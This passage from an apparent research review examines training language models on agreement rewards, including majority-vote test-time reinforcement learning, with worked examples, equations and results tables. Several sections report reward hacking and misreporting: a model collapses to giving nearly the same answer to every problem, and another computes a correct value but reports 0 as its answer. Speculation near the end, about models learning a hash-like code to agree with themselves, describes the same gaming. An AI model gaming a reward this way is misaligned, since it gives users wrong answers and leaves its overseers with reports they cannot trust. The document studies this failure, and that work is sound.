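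The paper assumes conditional independence and describes the discriminators as coming from distinct base models. But one of the DeepSeek models is a version of Qwen, and the generator is the same Qwen model as one of the discriminators. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the discriminators run and process their inputs separately. That isn't sufficient, because models that run separately can still share mistakes they learned from a common source.

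The published accuracies allow a rough check. If three discriminators made independent errors, their individual accuracies would determine the probability that at least two were right.

| Benchmark | Best discriminator before | Discriminators after | Majority vote after | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 90.9% to 91.7% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 85.0% to 86.2% | 87.0% | 94.5% |
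| MMLU | 62.7% | 68.2% to 69.0% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

After the procedure, the majority vote was only slightly more accurate than a single discriminator, and six to eight points below the accuracy expected if errors were independent. The discriminators evidently got many of the same questions wrong. On MMLU, their errors overlapped less at the start, when the majority vote was right on 50.8% of questions, almost exactly the 50.6% expected from independent errors.

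The procedure may therefore have made the discriminators more accurate and their remaining errors more alike. Or it may mainly have corrected mistakes on easier questions, leaving hard ones that all three models would have missed anyway. The main experiments don't include a comparison with three copies of one model, which would show how much the gains depend on using different models.

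## Experiments that train a model on agreement with its own answers

The discriminators in Peer Elicitation Games were different models, though closely related ones. Test-time reinforcement learning needs only one model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method, which trains a language model on questions without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with itself:

1. The model answers a question many times (64 in the original experiments), with random variation between attempts.
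2. A program collects the final answers and treats the most common one as correct.
3. Every attempt that gave this answer earns 1, and the others earn 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely, and the cycle starts again with the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the same questions they later used to test it, which is why the name includes "test-time". Other researchers have used the same reward on ordinary training questions.

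These experiments can test what rewarding agreement causes, which measurements of shared errors cannot. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for matching the vote among its own answers and the other for matching an answer key, and attribute any consistent difference to the reward.

### One model as its own peers

Each answer the model gives acts as a reporter, and its peers are the model's other answers to the same question. All the answers come from the same weights, so they share biases, and each update changes all future answers together. Training this way is therefore close to rewarding identical copies for agreeing, and such copies can switch to a new rule together without any of them losing reward by changing first.

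The main difference is that random sampling makes the attempts disagree. If the attempts were identical, they would all earn a reward of 1, and the algorithm would have no difference in reward to learn from. Disagreement also allows a correct minority answer to persist for a while.

The method also uses a vote instead of a payment rule. If 55% of attempts give one answer and 45% give another, a payment for matching a random peer averages 0.55 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. With enough attempts, the vote gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. The vote doesn't penalize chance agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets the maximum reward.

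### A wrong answer that starts with 55% of the attempts

Suppose a question has a wrong answer with 55% of the attempts and a right answer with 45%. The example uses an update rule from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, applied to a very large number of attempts. Each answer $a$ has a score $z_a$, and its share $p_a$ of the attempts is proportional to $e^{z_a}$. After each vote,

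$$z_a \leftarrow z_a + \eta\,p_a\,(r_a - \bar r),$$

where $r_a$ is the reward for answer $a$, $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is the step size. With two answers, each update raises the log-odds of the wrong one by $2\eta\,p(1-p)(r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{right}})$, where $p$ is its current share. The table shows that share with $\eta = 1$.

| Updates | Reward from majority vote | Reward for matching a random peer | Reward from an answer key |
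|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 43% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 31% |
| 3 | 82% | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 86% | 62% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 64% | 14% |

When the model is rewarded for matching the majority vote, the average reward equals the wrong answer's share, so it rises from 0.55 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 45% to 11%. Rewarding matches with a random peer moves the model in the same direction, but the first step is only a tenth as large. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general version of this result, in which training drives the probability of the initially most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

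With a limited number of attempts, the right answer sometimes wins the vote by luck. In the example, it wins 41% of votes with five attempts, about 21% with 64 and less than 0.1% with 1,000. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to luck from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More attempts reduce the first kind, but when the most likely answer is wrong, they make it more likely to win the vote. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether a confident majority is right.

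### Large gains without an answer key

Despite this, Zuo and colleagues found large improvements, mostly in mathematics. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
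| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among its own answers worked nearly as well as training it on the true answers to the same problems. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) later tested majority-vote training on 42 model-benchmark combinations, with three runs each, and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points.

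Part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71%, and its responses averaged 624 tokens.

The model becomes more accurate as well as more consistent. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of MATH-500 right by voting over 64 answers. After training, its single answers did better than that. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that this cannot happen if each vote affects only its own question, so what the model learns from one problem must help it with others.

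### False majorities and outside checks

The majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was wrong on about 34% of MATH-500 problems and 63% of AIME 2024 problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, which Wilson and colleagues studied, the figures were 25% on MATH-500 as a whole and 49% on its hardest level. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty.

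Many rewards can still be right when the vote is wrong. Suppose 10% of the attempts give the right answer, 17% give the most common wrong answer, and the remaining 73% are spread over many other wrong answers. The most common wrong answer wins the vote, but the 73% still earn 0, as they would with an answer key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In the 55/45 example, with only two answers, every reward is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first votes were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

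The 92% reward accuracy is only slightly better than giving every attempt a reward of 0. The untrained model solved AIME problems on about 13% of attempts, so all-zero rewards would have been correct about 87% of the time. In the 10/17/73 case, too, the few incorrect rewards are the ones that push the model towards the wrong answer.

Liao and colleagues add outside evidence to the vote. A second model translates each attempt's calculations into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt can count as, say, five votes instead of one. In the 55/45 example, if the check passes half of the right attempts, the right answer wins as long as the check passes fewer than 36% of the wrong ones, so even an unreliable check can reverse the vote.

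This version beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a few points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The check's verdicts on that model's attempts were right only 73% of the time.

The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Majority-vote training lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the answers, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The check works like a spot check in peer grading, except that a program supplies the trusted evidence.

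### How a question settles on one answer

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each problem through training for three models. Across all three, it classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as newly learned.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Degraded | Newly learned |
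|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Comparing "learned" with "degraded" problems is somewhat unfair to the method, because a problem counts as learned only if the model goes from no ability to success, but counts as degraded if accuracy drops on a problem it could initially solve. Accuracy also drops on some problems in any training run, so a run with true answers would be a useful baseline.

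The timing is better evidence of lock-in. Among Llama's problems that ended up degraded or were always wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Once a wrong majority had formed, the right answer rarely regained the majority. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a related pattern when Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024. The most common answer's share grew much faster when rewards were based on votes than when they were based on true answers, without a matching improvement in accuracy.

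Hwang and colleagues worked out how to predict which answer will win. If two answers start close together and each has its own independent score, the probability that the runner-up overtakes the leader is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the difference between the two scores and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. For the 55/45 example the gap is 0.20. With five attempts per vote, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.54, so the right answer eventually wins about 12% of training runs if the step size is 0.1, and 0.4% if it is 0.02. With 64 attempts and a step size of 0.1, it wins about 1%. Smaller steps and larger votes leave less room for a lucky start.

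In a real network the scores aren't independent. Lowering the probability of a rarely chosen answer also changes the scores of the two most likely answers, possibly by different amounts, and this can make the second overtake the first. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between scores before training and used them to simulate each run. They then trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, mostly one question at a time, until one option reached a probability of 95%.

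The forecasts of whether the initial leader would win had Brier scores between 0.12 and 0.16, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes by 0.06 to 0.08. The researchers continued to train on 1,792 settled questions, and none of the answers changed.

When the model trained on several questions together, the answer that led at the start won less often. With 64 questions sharing updates, it won 68% of the time, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% for questions trained alone. This could help explain Lin and colleagues' finding that right answers can lose even after winning most of the early votes. The forecasts cover only which answer will win, not whether it is right. They apply to single-letter answers, and long written solutions may behave differently.

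### Collapse to the same answer everywhere

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's original accuracy, and on two of the collections it matched training with an answer key. But longer training can destroy accuracy across all questions.

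On the third dataset, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The run with an answer key kept improving.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, that earned the full reward because all the model's attempts agreed. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. In peer prediction terms, the model had a correct signal but reported something else.

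Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. A small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when the researchers had no answer key and chose the problems by how strongly the attempts agreed. Using votes from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable, because the model being trained could no longer change the answers it had to match.

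Training on a small test set didn't cause the same collapse. With only 30 AIME problems, the model soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem, which left no differences in reward to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large supply of new problems keeps pushing the model to find a rule that produces agreement on all of them.

### Why wrong votes can still train a model well

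Wilson and colleagues offer a good explanation for the early gains. They used the same attempts to compare how training on majority votes and training on true answers would each change a model's weights. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error.

A model can improve on a problem even when the vote on that problem is wrong, because each update combines many problems. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems with wrong votes in one training batch. The combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because what the model learned from the other problems outweighed the wrong vote.

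This works when the mistakes have nothing in common. The useful parts of the updates partly point the same way across problems, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of problems, $B$. Unrelated errors point in different directions, and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes are wrong, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update is

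$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of an error and a correct contribution. $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the correct contributions align across problems. Wilson and colleagues measured $\rho_g$ at about 0.022 on problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's vote was right and found $\rho_e$ close to zero.

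Suppose 30% of votes are wrong and $s_e = s_g$. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.55 on average for a single problem, 0.21 for a batch of 256 and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors align as closely as the correct contributions do, $R$ falls only from 0.35 for a batch of 256 to 0.30 for a batch of 10,000.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting rewards based on the answer key. The table shows the update's estimated alignment with the correct update, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means it points partly in the opposite direction.

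| Share of rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to measurement error. Random mistakes did not detectably change the update's direction at any of these rates. Mistakes that followed a shared rule moved the update further from the correct direction as they became more common, and at about 31% it was roughly at right angles to the correct one. The majority vote on these problems gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts, and the resulting update had an alignment of 0.997.

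Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once rewarding agreement with the majority vote and once rewarding agreement with the answer key, using the same 256 problems at each step. After 20 updates, the right answer won the vote on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems with majority-vote training and 84.5% with answer-key training, up from 74.7% before training. The accuracy of single answers rose by almost the same amount in both runs, 24 and 26 percentage points. Majority-vote training corrected 13 of the 66 hardest-level problems that the original model got wrong by majority vote, none of which were in its training data.

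The training experiment is short and uses only one model. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models have also improved under rewards unrelated to correctness, so the comparison between the two runs is more informative than the size of the gains.

### When both results can be true

The harm from wrong votes can be almost negligible in one update but build up over many. Wilson and colleagues followed nine consecutive updates and found that the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This accumulation may not matter much over twenty updates, but Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed after several hundred.

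Batch size may matter too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared, correct part of the update begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per batch. They used 256, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16. The experiments also used different models and problems, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed.

Errors can also build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, because it can be rewarded for the same wrong majority answer each time. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, and Lin and colleagues also trained repeatedly on small benchmarks. Wilson and colleagues drew about 5,100 problems from a pool of 29,000 over 20 batches, so their model mostly saw new questions.

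The errors can also become correlated during training. At first, a model may make a different mistake on each problem, and the effects of these mistakes on training largely cancel. But if it starts giving the same answer, such as 0, to many unrelated questions, every vote for 0 pushes the model in the same direction, and larger batches no longer average out the errors. A widespread misconception could have this effect from the start. The shift during training would explain why early success is followed by collapse, though no experiment described here has tracked the direction of the errors into a collapse.

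Researchers disagree about one proposed remedy, which is to take votes from a fixed copy of the original model. Shafayat and colleagues got comparable accuracy this way. Wilson and colleagues found that the fixed copy's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced much less of the correct update. Using a fixed copy may therefore make learning more stable but slower.

None of these experiments penalized chance agreement. The bonus-penalty payment would give a model nothing for answering 0 to every question, which would remove the reward for that kind of collapse. In the 55/45 example, the wrong answer would still earn more than the right one if neither is common on other questions, because the penalty would be close to zero for both. A model could also learn a more varied code, such as a hash of the question, and still be rewarded for agreeing with itself.

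The experiments also leave out strategic reporters, who know both the right answer and the popular mistake and choose which to give. Training can produce misreporting without that choice because it rewards whatever answers agree, as with the model that worked out 68.4 grams but answered 0.
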